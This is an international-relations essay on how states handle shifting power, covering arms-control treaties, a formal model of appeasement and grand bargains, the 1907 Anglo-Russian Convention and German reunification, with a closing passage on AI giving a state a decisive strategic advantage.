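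The two governments had other aims as well. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration wanted disarmament, stability and an advantage over the Soviet Union all at once. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) sees arms control as part of a wider effort to prevent war, in which the two superpowers tried to contain challenges to their joint dominance that might have drawn them into conflict. The treaty could keep both countries vulnerable even if their leaders never agreed on why that was desirable.

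Like the Washington treaty, the ABM Treaty relied on what each side could see for itself. Coe and Vaynman argue that much better satellites explain why talks on a nuclear freeze failed in 1964 but later talks produced the agreements of 1972. The treaty forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. They detected the violation long before it could alter the balance of power, but the Soviet Union denied it for years. It admitted the violation in 1989 and took the unfinished radar down.

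Smaller weapons needed closer inspection. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, many of which moved on trucks. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised it could not accept them itself, and the negotiators agreed on narrower ones. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others. This is the best evidence for Coe and Vaynman's argument, because a change in the method of inspection made a deal possible between the same two rivals.

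None of these arrangements could stop a country from leaving openly. Either side could withdraw from the ABM Treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states armed with a few missiles. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

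In 1972 the Soviet Union could have answered American missile defences by building more missiles, which cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. By 2001 Russia was much poorer, and its main response was to abandon START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The United States could therefore leave the ABM Treaty with few consequences. It eventually deployed 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, far too few to stop a Russian attack, so both countries remained vulnerable without the treaty. Russia nevertheless developed new weapons designed to get past missile defences, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin blamed the American withdrawal for them.

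### US-Russian limits in late 2026

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, it capped each side's deployed strategic warheads and bombs at 1,550, about 30 percent below the limit in a 2002 treaty. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so the two sides had lost most of their means of checking compliance before the limits ended.

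New START expired on 5 February 2026. *After New START* (2026) notes that this left American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons without any treaty or agreement restricting them for the first time since the early 1970s. Putin had offered to observe the treaty's central limits informally for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States never formally replied and that President Trump called for a better treaty instead. Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

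The two governments have made little progress since then. In August Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to discuss keeping the limits. By late September the Russian government was complaining that talks on a replacement should already have begun, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

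China is a large part of the difficulty. American officials want a new agreement to cover China's growing arsenal as well as Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. China refuses to join, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller and that the United States and Russia should make cuts first. Chadefaux describes this problem of having more than one rival. A limit that would satisfy Russia could leave the United States weaker against China, and China would be accepting a limit while still building up its arsenal.

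Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026), they repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no negotiations on arms limits.

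## One large settlement backed by a threat of war

A rising state may gain little from an arms limit except the money it saves. Under a grand bargain, it also gets a generous share of whatever is in dispute, but faces the threat of war if it starts arming again. *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* (Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel, 2025) uses a formal model to show when such a deal can last. Its main historical case is the 1907 agreement between Britain and Russia over their rivalry in Asia.

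### Arming as a choice

In Powell's earlier model, power shifts by itself, but here the rising state has to fund each shift. Its economy produces a surplus every period, which it can spend on arms or on other things, such as welfare at home.

In each period, the rising state first decides whether to arm. Arming costs it k and immediately lowers the declining state's chance of winning a war by a fixed amount, Δ. The declining state sees this choice and either starts a war, which ends the game, or demands a share x of the disputed good. If the rising state accepts, the game moves to the next period, and if it refuses, they fight. After T rounds of arming, the declining state has no chance of winning, so the rising state would gain nothing from further arms.

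In the model's formal definition of appeasement, the rising state arms in every period until it can shift power no further, and each time the declining state concedes just enough to reach a settlement and avoid war. In a grand bargain, the two states reach a stable peace before the power shift is complete. From then on, the declining state repeats the same offer, and the rising state accepts it and never arms again. A grand bargain can come at the start or after years of appeasement.

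### How small shifts add up to a reason for war

Suppose the declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and each round of arming by the rising state lowers that chance by 0.02, so the whole shift takes 30 rounds. If they fought, each side would lose 0.05 of the good in every later period. The future again has a weight of 0.9, and the rising state gives up 0.15 of one period's good for each round of arming.

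These numbers meet the model's four conditions:

- Arming pays. A gain of 0.02 in this and every later period is worth 0.20 of one period's good, more than the 0.15 it costs.
- Each step is small enough that the declining state would always choose concessions over war if its rival's arms were free.
- Enough steps lie ahead to make war better than appeasement once arms do cost something.
- Each step is smaller than what the two states would save by avoiding both a war and a round of arming, which leaves room for a deal.

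The third condition is surprising. Suppose the rising state has armed once, so that its rival's chance of winning is 0.58. If they fight now, the rising state can expect 0.42 − 0.05 = 0.37 of the good, and it can stop buying arms because the war will have settled the dispute. It will reject any peace worth less. But under appeasement it will pay for another 29 rounds of arms, so the declining state must also cover that expense.

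Averaged over time, with later periods counting for less, this compensation comes to 0.129 of the good, while war would waste only 0.10. The declining state therefore fights, because it gets 0.53 from war and about 0.50 from appeasement.

Krainin also found that slow shifts can cause war, but the problem in his model is how much power the declining state will eventually lose, whereas in this model it is the rising state's military spending. The compensation depends on how many rounds remain and what each one costs. It would be just as large if each round changed the odds by less, as long as arming was still worthwhile.

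### Why a generous offer can hold

A grand bargain avoids both the spending on arms and the losses of war. Suppose the declining state demands 0.60 of the good in every period and leaves its rival 0.40.

| Outcome | Declining state | Rising state | Lost to war or arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeasement | 0.501 | 0.355 | 0.144 |
| War after the first round of arming | 0.530 | 0.355 | 0.115 |
| Grand bargain at 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 |

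Both states do better under the bargain, but each might still try to cheat. The rising state could take its generous share and then arm. The declining state would then fight, leaving the rising state with 0.355 instead of 0.40.

The declining state could also break the deal by demanding more once the rising state had spent that period's surplus on other things. The rising state would then start arming in the next period, and war would follow. Even if the declining state first got the whole good for one period, it would average only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.577, less than the 0.60 it gets by keeping the deal.

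A stable offer can be any x in the range

p − cD ≤ x ≤ p − Δ + cR + (1 − δ)k.

The range runs from the point where the declining state gets only what it could win by fighting immediately (0.55 in the example) to the point where the rising state gets only what it could win by arming and then fighting (0.645).

The threat of war must still be credible after the rising state breaks the deal. By then power has shifted and a war would not reverse that, so the declining state would fight only to prevent the rounds still to come. In the example, it prefers war if at least 13 rounds remain. With 12 left, appeasement wastes slightly less than war, so the declining state would return to small concessions. The rising state would foresee this and arm. A bargain backed by war is therefore possible only while the declining state's chance of winning is at least 0.28.

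If the rising state could arm only once, the threat of war would never be credible, because once the state had armed there would be no further arming to prevent. A bargain over a first nuclear weapon is different because a rival that discovers the programme in time can attack before the weapon is ready.

### What the model leaves open

War is also an equilibrium under these conditions, meaning neither state could do better by changing only its own plan. If the rising state expects a war whatever it does, it will arm first, and if the declining state expects endless arming, it will fight. The model cannot predict whether two states will fight or reach a grand bargain, or what share they would agree on.

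Frendem and colleagues think this helps explain why statistical studies find only a weak link between shifting power and war. It also means that neither a war nor a peaceful settlement would refute the theory, so they look at which options leaders considered. Under the theory, a government that expects a short and slow power shift should favour appeasement. A government that expects a long or rapid shift, or a shock that will bring large new demands, should reject appeasement and consider both war and a grand bargain.

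Economic growth can make a state stronger even if it chooses not to buy more arms. A grand bargain can survive such shifts in power only if they total no more than cD + cR − Δ + (1 − δ)k. In the example this limit is 0.095, or nearly five rounds of arming, and the deal lasts up to that limit only if the declining state asks for no more than 0.55 at the start. The declining state can also pay to offset its rival's growth, for instance by modernising its own forces or finding allies. Beyond the limit the two states have to renegotiate, and the paper concedes that they could not support a grand bargain if outside forces shifted power far and fast.

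They cite in their defence a machine-learning study in which military investment predicted victory in war better than economic output did. This is only partly reassuring, because a rich state with a small army may do badly in a war today but can build a large army later, as the United States did after 1940.

### Appeasing Russia, 1873 to 1895

In the second half of the nineteenth century, Russia expanded through Central Asia towards British India. British officials knew that a full invasion of India was impractical. But a rebellion in 1857 had shown how fragile their rule was, and they feared that even a small Russian force could bring it down.

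The two foreign ministers, Lord Granville and Prince Gorchakov, first tried to divide the region in an exchange in 1873. According to Texas A&M International University, the agreement was vague, and Russia expanded further south almost immediately.

In March 1885 Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh, on a border that Britain had promised to help defend. The British prime minister, William Gladstone, obtained emergency funds for a war but kept negotiating. Russia kept Panjdeh and gave up Zulfiqar, further west, and the two sides then argued until September about how far Zulfiqar extended. The final agreement covered about a quarter of the Russo-Afghan border and did not restrict Russian troops or railways. A new crisis soon followed at the eastern end of the border, in the Pamir mountains, where Britain made another concession in 1895.

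Frendem and colleagues classify all three concessions as appeasement. Each dealt with a single dispute, and Russia kept strengthening its position afterwards. The researchers find no sign that Gladstone or his critics considered a wider settlement in 1885.

Russia may have had less of a plan than this suggests. *Beyond the 'Great Game'*, a study of the Anglo-Afghan war of 1878–80, argues that Russia accidentally triggered that war by hastily trying to put pressure on Britain. Frendem and colleagues reply that their theory requires Russia to expand but does not depend on who decided to. That is a fair answer for appeasement, but it is less convincing for a grand bargain, because a government that cannot control its officers cannot keep a promise to stop expanding.

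### Railways and Grey's three options

Around 1900 British officials began to expect much faster Russian expansion. Russia's railway had reached Tashkent in 1898, and there were plans to extend it to Termez, on the Afghan border. A War Office study of 1907 concluded that, with a few more connecting lines, Russia could send a "practically unlimited" number of men anywhere in the region.

Persia was another worry. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1902), an opposition member complained that Britain had refused to guarantee a loan to Persia in 1900 and that Russia had lent the money instead. Russia's terms barred Persia from borrowing elsewhere or granting any railway concessions until 1910. He feared that Russia would next obtain a railway to Bandar Abbas, near the mouth of the Persian Gulf, and a commercial harbour that would eventually become a naval base. He suggested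 giving Russia first claim to build railways in northern Persia and Britain the same right in the south, which was close to what the two countries agreed in 1907.

The same year, Edward Grey, who became foreign secretary in 1905, described three policies. Britain could offer "perpetual resistance to Russian expansion everywhere in Asia", at a serious risk of war. It could seek one agreement covering all its disputes with Russia in Asia. Or it could go on conceding one point at a time, which Grey called intolerable because Britain eventually gave way and still earned "odium and enmity and friction".

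Grey's rejection of appeasement strongly supports the theory, but the evidence that he considered war attractive is weaker. He described resistance as a policy that risked war, and he preferred an agreement if Russia would accept one. Lord Hamilton, the minister for India, also wanted a settlement soon, because "time is on Russia's side". Lord Curzon, the viceroy of India, was describing the commitment problem when he objected that an agreement was impossible because no government with Russia's advantages would ever set a limit on its own expansion.

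Britain came close to war in October 1904, after a Russian fleet bound for Asia mistakenly fired on British fishing boats at Dogger Bank in the North Sea. Several ministers wanted to fight, and the Royal Navy prepared to intercept the Russian ships at Gibraltar, but Lord Lansdowne, the foreign secretary, obtained an apology and compensation. The crisis shows that a British threat of war was believable, but it is poor evidence that Britain wanted a preventive war, because the immediate cause was anger over the attack.

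### The Convention of 1907

Britain and Russia signed their Convention in St Petersburg on 31 August 1907 and ratified it on 23 September, according to Qatar Digital Library's *Convention between the United Kingdom and Russia*. The Convention covered Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet, an area of about 3.5 million square kilometres.

In Persia, Russia got a large zone in the north and Britain a smaller one in the south-east, with a neutral zone between them. *Encyclopaedia Iranica* quotes Britain's promise not to seek concessions for railways, banks, telegraphs or roads in the Russian zone. Russia made a matching promise about the British zone, which included Bandar Abbas, so it could not extend its railways to the Indian Ocean there. Frendem and colleagues add that Russia agreed not to seek a port on that ocean. Russia also accepted that Afghanistan lay outside its sphere of influence. Tibet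 Justice Center's *Treaties and Conventions Relating to Tibet* shows that both countries promised not to seek railways, roads, telegraphs or mines in Tibet, or to send representatives to Lhasa, its capital.

The deal therefore limited where Russia could build. Earl Percy attacked it in the House of Commons in February 1908, pointing out that Russia could still extend its own railways up to the Afghan frontier. He also complained, in Hansard's *The Anglo-Russian Convention*, that the British zone was mostly desert, while the Russian zone contained a trade route that carried nearly £1 million of British goods a year. He warned that earlier concessions to Russia had led to "further and more acute controversies". Grey replied, according to Papers Past's *The Anglo-Russian Agreement*, that the Convention made world peace more secure, and he denied that Britain had sacrificed great commercial prospects.

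Percy was right about the text, but Russia did more than it required. Russia dropped its planned railway from Tashkent to Termez because, with less tension, there was no longer a military reason to build it. It also consulted Britain about a railway across Persia and planned to build it jointly with Britain and France. It made no significant new demands in Central Asia in the following years. This conduct is the best evidence that the 1907 agreement differed from the earlier ones, although Russia could have revived the Termez plan at any time.

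It is less clear that the threat of war restrained Russia. Alexander Izvolsky, its foreign minister, did tell the British that any Russian action in Afghanistan after the signing would "constitute an act of war". But neither Grey nor Arthur Nicolson, his ambassador, relied mainly on Britain's readiness to fight. Grey expected the agreement to hold if general relations with Russia were good, and Nicolson thought breaking it would not be in Russia's interests.

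### Defeat by Japan and fear of Germany

Russia may have signed in 1907 simply because it was weak, having lost many men and a great deal of ammunition and money in its defeat by Japan in 1904–05. Frendem and colleagues answer that the British still feared it. Charles Hardinge, the ambassador in St Petersburg before Nicolson, thought Russia might turn its whole strength against India after making peace. Another ambassador noted that Russia had kept 250,000 men in the field against Japan at the end of a single railway more than 3,000 miles long.

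That explains why Britain still wanted a deal. The defeat probably helps explain why Russia accepted one, since Lansdowne had opened talks in 1903 and made no progress before the war. The model can accommodate this. If the declining state's chance in the example rose from 0.6 to 0.7, the range of stable offers would move up by 0.1 and five more rounds of arming would remain, which would make its threat more credible. A rising state's temporary setback may give the declining state its best opportunity to settle.

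Others see the Convention as a move against Germany. Grey wrote of an understanding with Russia and France, "If it is necessary to check Germany it could then be done." Yet Germany rarely came up in the negotiations, except when Russia insisted that the agreement was not directed against it and when both sides agreed to keep German influence out of Persia. Taylor thought the Convention had "little to do with Germany". Jolly, in *The Central Asian Paradigm*, argues that Russia mattered more to British foreign policy than Germany did, but his evidence is from 1885 to 1895, before Germany began building its battle fleet.

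Frendem and colleagues treat Germany's rise as one of the shocks that can push a declining state towards a grand bargain, so the German explanation is compatible with theirs but harder to distinguish from it. Russia's behaviour afterwards helps a little. In their model the rising state stops arming, whereas Russia kept growing stronger in Europe and, with British encouragement, turned to opposing Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Britain wanted Russian power kept away from India and did not mind if it grew elsewhere.

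Russian strength did worry Germany and Austria-Hungary. The Convention had not limited the strength that alarmed German leaders in 1914. A bargain that reassures one declining state can therefore make the commitment problem worse for another.

The agreement lasted only about ten years, because the Soviet government renounced the tsar's treaties in 1918. Britain and Russia were allies in the First World War for the last few of those years, so the agreement was tested in peacetime for seven. Frendem and colleagues accept that nobody can know how long the deal would have held. Seven quiet years are still more than the 1885 agreement achieved, but they provide little evidence about a model in which the bargain has to last indefinitely.

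### How the American settlements fit

By the same definitions, Britain's settlements with the United States between 1846 and 1903 were appeasement. Each dealt with one or a few disputes, none restricted the growth of the American navy, and Britain did not threaten war if the United States kept building. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 looks more like a grand bargain because it limited arms, but Britain offered no disputed territory in return and did not intend to fight to enforce it.

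That classification is hard to reconcile with the theory. Under the theory, a declining state should choose appeasement when it expects a short, slow shift in power and no outside shocks. American power grew quickly for decades, and Britain also faced several other rivals. Similar pressures turned British leaders against appeasing Russia, yet they kept appeasing the United States.

The difference may be the number of concessions Britain expected to make. In the model, each round of arming leads to a new demand, but American power could keep growing after the United States wanted nothing more from Britain. Russia's railways, by contrast, ran towards India, and British leaders saw no obvious limit to Russia's demands.

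## Alliances and institutions that bound Germany

A grand bargain needs a credible threat of war. Britain and France had no such threat against Germany in 1990, so they had to rely on institutions that made it hard for Germany to act alone. The Soviet Union, which was losing power much faster, accepted the same settlement but got less lasting protection from it.

### How an alliance can restrain its own members

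States often form alliances partly to control one another. The historian Paul Schroeder argued in a 1976 essay that alliances were "tools of management" as well as weapons of power. Germany's 1879 alliance with Austria-Hungary promised help against a Russian attack but not in a war that Austria-Hungary started. Bismarck could therefore use it to hold Vienna back in the Balkans. In July 1914 a different German government used the same alliance to encourage Austria-Hungary to act against Serbia. Influence over an ally therefore helps keep the peace only if the government that has it wants restraint.

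Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, explains why a strong state might also agree to restrain itself. The winner of a great war can dominate weaker states, leave them to their own quarrels, or join them in institutions that limit the winner as well as the others. Under the last choice, which Ikenberry calls strategic restraint, the winner gives up some immediate gains, and in return the weaker states accept rules that suit it over the long run. He compares the result with a constitution, which limits how much the losers of an election can lose. Such limits ease the commitment problem if they hold.

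NATO, the alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries formed in 1949, went well beyond a promise of mutual defence. According to *The nature and sources of liberal international order* (Deudney and Ikenberry, 1999), NATO members planned their forces together, set up international commands and deliberately made it difficult to leave. An army that depends on allied headquarters and supplies would struggle to fight a war its allies opposed. Foreign troops on a member's soil can watch for preparations for war, and its government would have to send them home before attacking a neighbour.

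Pooling industries can restrain a country before it builds up its arms. From 1952 the European Coal and Steel Community put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority that decided by majority vote. None of the six could easily expand its arms production alone or in secret.

Members can leave an institution, so what a member would lose by leaving matters more than the voting rules. In the running example, the declining state needs a secure two-thirds of the good to keep the peace, but the rising state will be strong enough to claim at least 0.6. If an institution left the rising state only a third, it would gain about 0.27 of the good in every period by leaving. It will stay only if leaving would lose it at least that much per period in trade, protection or goodwill. A one-time penalty would have to equal about 2.7 periods' worth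 of the whole good.

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, a review of Ikenberry's book, the political scientist Randall Schweller doubts that institutions can restrain a strong state, arguing that they are either tools of the strong or too weak to bind them. Robert Jervis partly agrees in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters with Nau and Schweller, but he thinks Schweller looks only at the moment of decision. By then, years of membership may have changed what a government wants and what weapons it has. One of his examples is Germany, which has no nuclear weapons partly because NATO had already met many of its needs for security and status.

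### Rearming West Germany, 1950 to 1955

When war broke out in Korea in 1950, the United States wanted West German soldiers to help defend western Europe. France, which Germany had invaded ten years earlier, proposed a European Defence Community, in which German units would serve in a European army and West Germany would have no national army. Six governments signed the treaty in May 1952, but the French parliament rejected it in August 1954.

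The Western governments agreed on a replacement within weeks and signed it in Paris on 23 October 1954. The Paris agreements ended the occupation of West Germany and opened the way for it to join NATO, which it did in May 1955. They placed its combat forces under NATO's supreme commander, who was always an American. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and would not use force to reunify the country or change its borders. A new agency would check compliance with the arms limits. Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent unless a majority of its partners in a separate European defence treaty agreed that it could withdraw them.

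The French parliament rejected the more binding plan, a European army, and accepted one that gave West Germany a national army. The new plan included a lasting British commitment and kept the Americans in command, which suggests France valued outside protection more than tight control of Germany. But the European army would also have absorbed many French troops, and some deputies objected mainly to that.

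Adenauer's promise also had a gap, because it covered only manufacture on German territory. In 1957 and 1958, France, Italy and West Germany secretly planned to develop nuclear weapons together. Building them in France would not have broken his promise. Charles de Gaulle ended the project soon after returning to power in 1958, and West Germany later closed the gap by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

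The Paris agreements also left the country's final borders undecided. According to *The Reunification of Germany* (Frowein 1992), the three Western powers had agreed with West Germany in 1952 that the borders would have to wait for a peace settlement with Germany as a whole. The Western powers and the Soviet Union all kept their rights over Berlin and reunification, so any German government that wanted unity would need the consent of all four.

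### What Thatcher and Mitterrand feared

The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989. Less than three weeks later, Chancellor Helmut Kohl announced a ten-point plan for German unity without consulting Britain or France. Margaret Thatcher had told Mikhail Gorbachev in September that Britain did not want a united Germany. The French ambassador to West Germany argued that unity would produce "a Europe dominated by Germany", according to the Belfer Center. President François Mitterrand considered military and even nuclear cooperation with Britain as a counterweight.

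Mitterrand wanted to tie Germany more closely to Europe, above all through a common currency. By the late 1980s West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, largely determined interest rates in neighbouring countries, because those countries had tied their currencies to the mark. A European central bank would give France a vote on decisions it otherwise had to follow. At a summit in Strasbourg in December 1989, Kohl agreed to open treaty negotiations on monetary union by the end of 1990. At the same summit, European leaders endorsed the right of the German people to regain their unity.

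The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 created the European Central Bank and set a timetable for the single currency. When the euro began in 1999, the head of the Bundesbank had one of 17 votes on the new bank's governing council. Germany received important concessions in return. The bank was in Frankfurt and independent of governments, and its main task was to keep prices stable, as the Bundesbank's had been.

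Some French and German politicians have since described the euro as a concession Germany made in exchange for unification. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argues in *The Choice for Europe* (1998) that economic interests mattered far more. European leaders had commissioned a plan for monetary union in June 1988, well before anyone expected the Berlin Wall to open. Unification therefore cannot explain where the idea came from, but it probably made Kohl readier to commit to a date. It also gave Mitterrand a reason to treat that commitment as a test of German intentions.

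Monetary union did nothing to reassure Thatcher, who thought Germany would dominate a more united Europe. She wrote in her memoirs that balancing German power required American engagement and close relations between Britain and France. She accepted German reunification once it was clear that the United States supported it and that Germany would stay in NATO with American troops on its soil. She had little choice by then, so her acceptance is weak evidence that she felt safe.

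### The terms of the Two Plus Four Treaty

The two German states negotiated the settlement with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, so it is known as the Two Plus Four Treaty. All six states signed it in Moscow on 12 September 1990. The *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1991) gave the united Germany full sovereignty and ended the four powers' rights over it.

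In return, Germany accepted its existing borders as final and gave up all territorial claims on other countries, including the lands east of the Oder and Neisse rivers that Poland had held since 1945. It also agreed to confirm the border in a separate treaty with Poland and to remove anything in its constitution that conflicted with these commitments. One clause had allowed other parts of Germany to join the Federal Republic. East Germany used it to join on 3 October 1990, and repealing the clause meant that no other territory could join the same way.

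The treaty's arms limits were broader than those of 1954. Germany renounced possessing and controlling nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as well as making them. It also agreed to cut its armed forces to 370,000 within three to four years, with no more than 345,000 in the army and air force. West Germany alone had nearly 500,000 soldiers at the time, so the united country would have smaller armed forces than West Germany had before.

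The treaty required Soviet troops to leave eastern Germany by the end of 1994. Until then, only German units outside NATO's command structure could be stationed there, apart from the allied troops already in Berlin. Afterwards, German units under NATO could move in, but the treaty permanently barred foreign forces and nuclear weapons. Germany kept the right to belong to alliances, and the treaty did not address whether other countries could join them.

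The signing nearly fell through at the last minute because Britain wanted NATO allies to be able to hold exercises in eastern Germany. The six governments settled the dispute with a short agreed minute, under which the German government would decide what "deployed" meant, reasonably and with regard for everyone's security.

### Whether American protection did the work

In her talk to the Henry Jackson Society, Schake objected to this case on the grounds that the United States protected Britain, France and Germany alike. If she is right, Britain and France could accept a stronger Germany because the United States would have stopped it from threatening them, whatever the institutions did.

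A declining state can trust an outside protector instead of trusting the rising state. In the running example, if the protector's help would keep the declining state's later chance of winning at 0.8, the declining state has to believe that this help is at least 53 percent likely. Without a protector, it would need the same confidence in its rival's restraint.

The French choice in 1954 and Thatcher's priorities in 1990 both support Schake's argument. The later evidence is less favourable. The United States cut its forces in Germany from about 250,000 in 1990 to about 35,000, and Germany's neighbours did not arm against it, though they still had an American guarantee.

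*The Rules-Based International Order* (Trachtenberg, 2025) describes a sharper change. Shortly before he became chancellor in 2025, Friedrich Merz spoke of an "epochal rupture" with the United States, and Germany then began a large military build-up. Britain still signed a treaty with Germany in July 2025 in which each promised to help the other if attacked. If only American protection had contained old fears of Germany, doubts about that protection should have revived them. The treaty is therefore evidence that more than an American guarantee now protects the peace between the two countries, though it is not a clean test, because fear of Russia also gave them a strong reason to cooperate.

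The effects of the institutions are also hard to separate from those of the protector. Deudney and Ikenberry point out that NATO's supporters meant it to tie the United States to Europe as well as to restrain the Europeans. The United States could also break its promise, and the joint commands and bases made it harder for it to leave. Schweller could answer that these ties would not stop a strong state that had decided to go. In his reply to Jervis, he proposes a test. If institutions have a lasting effect of their own, their members should keep following the rules even as the leading state grows weaker.

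### Whether Germany had changed its aims

Germany may no longer have wanted to do what its neighbours feared. Deudney and Ikenberry note that the Western allies imposed a constitution committed to peace, which the German public came to value. In a letter replying to Ikenberry and Schweller, Henry Nau argues that democracies feel less threatened by one another's power because they share standards for when a government may use force. On this view, NATO and the European Community lasted because their members already trusted each other.

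Germany's later behaviour fits this explanation. After the last Russian troops left in August 1994, nobody could enforce the ceiling of 370,000 troops, but German governments kept cutting the armed forces to about half that number. A country waiting for a chance to abandon restraint would have kept its forces close to the limit.

But changed aims were not enough to reassure Thatcher and Mitterrand. West Germany had been a peaceful democracy for forty years by 1989, and they still feared what a larger Germany might do. Jervis takes their opposition to unification as a reminder that people know the future can differ from the past. Kohl added to the doubts by refusing for months to confirm Germany's border with Poland unconditionally.

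Accepting the binding arrangements allowed Germany to show its intentions, because a country with no plans to dominate Europe loses little by accepting them. The signal was weak in 1990, since even an ambitious Germany would have accepted the limits to get the four powers' consent to reunification. It became more convincing later, when Germany gave up the mark and kept its forces small even though it was already reunified.

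### Why the Soviet Union agreed

German unification meant that the Soviet Union would suddenly lose its most important ally, East Germany, where it had more than 330,000 soldiers. It could have refused to give up its occupation rights or withdraw its troops, but keeping the troops there would have been expensive and might have required force against the population. Gorbachev also needed Western credit for a failing economy, and in March 1990 East Germans voted heavily for parties that favoured quick unification.

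Ikenberry argues that Western institutions also made the loss easier to accept. Soviet leaders could see that NATO and the European Community limited what a united Germany could do, so they had less to fear from its growth. The American secretary of state, James Baker, made this argument to Gorbachev in Moscow on 9 February 1990, saying that a neutral Germany might build its own nuclear weapons, whereas a Germany inside NATO would rely on American ones.

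Frowein records that the next day Gorbachev and Kohl agreed that the Germans alone had the right to decide whether to live in one state. Gorbachev resisted a united Germany's membership in NATO until the summer and gave his final consent when he met Kohl at Arkhyz in the Caucasus in July. In September Germany promised 12 billion marks, plus an interest-free loan of 3 billion, to pay for withdrawing Soviet troops and housing them at home.

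Money and the lack of good alternatives probably explain more of the Soviet decision than Ikenberry allows. His argument also covers only one of the dangers Moscow faced. NATO could restrain Germany, but it had no rule against admitting new members.

| Subject | What the Soviet Union received | Form | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| German armed forces | A ceiling of 370,000 | German declaration recorded in the treaty | The forces shrank to about half that size |
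| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Germany would not make, possess or control them | Treaty | Germany has kept to this |
| Eastern Germany | No foreign forces or nuclear weapons | Treaty | No allied combat units moved in |
| Cost of withdrawal | 12 billion marks and a loan | Separate agreement | Germany paid, and the troops left in 1994 |
| NATO beyond Germany | Assurances in early 1990 | Spoken | Sixteen countries joined between 1999 and 2024 |

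### The assurances of February 1990

In the same conversation on 9 February, Baker asked Gorbachev whether he would prefer a united Germany outside NATO or one inside it with an assurance that NATO's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" eastward. Gorbachev said that any extension of NATO's zone would be unacceptable, and Baker agreed. The next day, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, told his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, that NATO would not expand to the east.

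Russian leaders have long said that the West broke this promise when Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999. Joshua Shifrinson supports part of their case in *Deal or No Deal?* (2016), arguing that great powers often rely on informal understandings and that American officials led Moscow to expect a limit on NATO. On 6 February, Genscher told the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, that his idea of not extending NATO applied to other countries besides East Germany.

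Mark Kramer argues in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009) that the talks with Moscow were only about East Germany. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's own alliance, still existed, and nobody was negotiating over Polish or Hungarian membership of NATO. By the end of February, President George H. W. Bush and Kohl had replaced Baker's wording with an agreement that all of Germany should belong to NATO, with a special military status for the east. Gorbachev eventually accepted those terms.

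Both sides of the dispute over NATO enlargement can quote Gorbachev. He said in a 2014 interview that nobody had discussed NATO expansion in 1990, but also that the later enlargement violated the spirit of the assurances he had received that year.

The records show that Western ministers offered an assurance broad enough for Soviet officials to apply to eastern Europe, but not that the two sides agreed on a commitment about other countries. The Soviet Union also had a chance to ask for such a commitment in writing. According to Dodis' *Memo for the Foreign Minister of the Soviet Union, Eduard Shevardnaze* (2019), Soviet officials prepared their own draft of the final settlement after Arkhyz and planned to exchange it for a Western draft before 15 August. The final treaty restricted NATO only in eastern Germany.

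### A treaty limit and an assurance

When a treaty sets a limit, both sides can argue about a breach from the same text. The Two Plus Four Treaty bans the stationing of foreign forces in the former East Germany. In October 2024 Germany opened a naval headquarters there, in Rostock, with staff from several NATO countries. Russia protested that this broke the treaty, and Germany replied that it was a German headquarters under a German admiral. That dispute was limited to a few officers in one building, whereas the two sides still disagree about which countries Baker's spoken assurance covered.

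A ratified treaty also binds later governments, at least in law. Baker's words did not bind any legislature, and the administration that decided to enlarge NATO took office three years after he spoke. The Two Plus Four Treaty has no end date and, unlike the ABM Treaty, no withdrawal clause.

Even a written limit on NATO's expansion might not have held. The written terms survived partly because they required Germany to give up so little. For example, the ban on foreign troops in eastern Germany hardly mattered once Poland was in NATO, because allied forces could be stationed in Poland instead. A ban on new members would have shut out several governments that badly wanted to join, and Russia in the 1990s was too weak to punish a breach.

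Even so, Soviet negotiators could have tested the assurance by asking Western governments to put it in the treaty. If those governments had refused, Gorbachev would have known how little it was worth while he still had troops in Germany and could withhold the Soviet signature.

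## How AI could change the size and speed of power shifts

The Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons when it accepted German unification, so its survival did not depend on Western restraint. An AI system that outperformed people at nearly all intellectual work might take that protection away from a rival. Some analysts think such a system could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as the ability to get one's way in every field of power and keep that position indefinitely.

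AI would create a severe commitment problem only if the leading country's advantage grew faster than rivals could copy it and gave that country the military means to defeat retaliation, including nuclear retaliation. Rivals would also have to see this coming while they could still act. If they missed it, they would lose power without a war, but they might also attack if they wrongly expected it.

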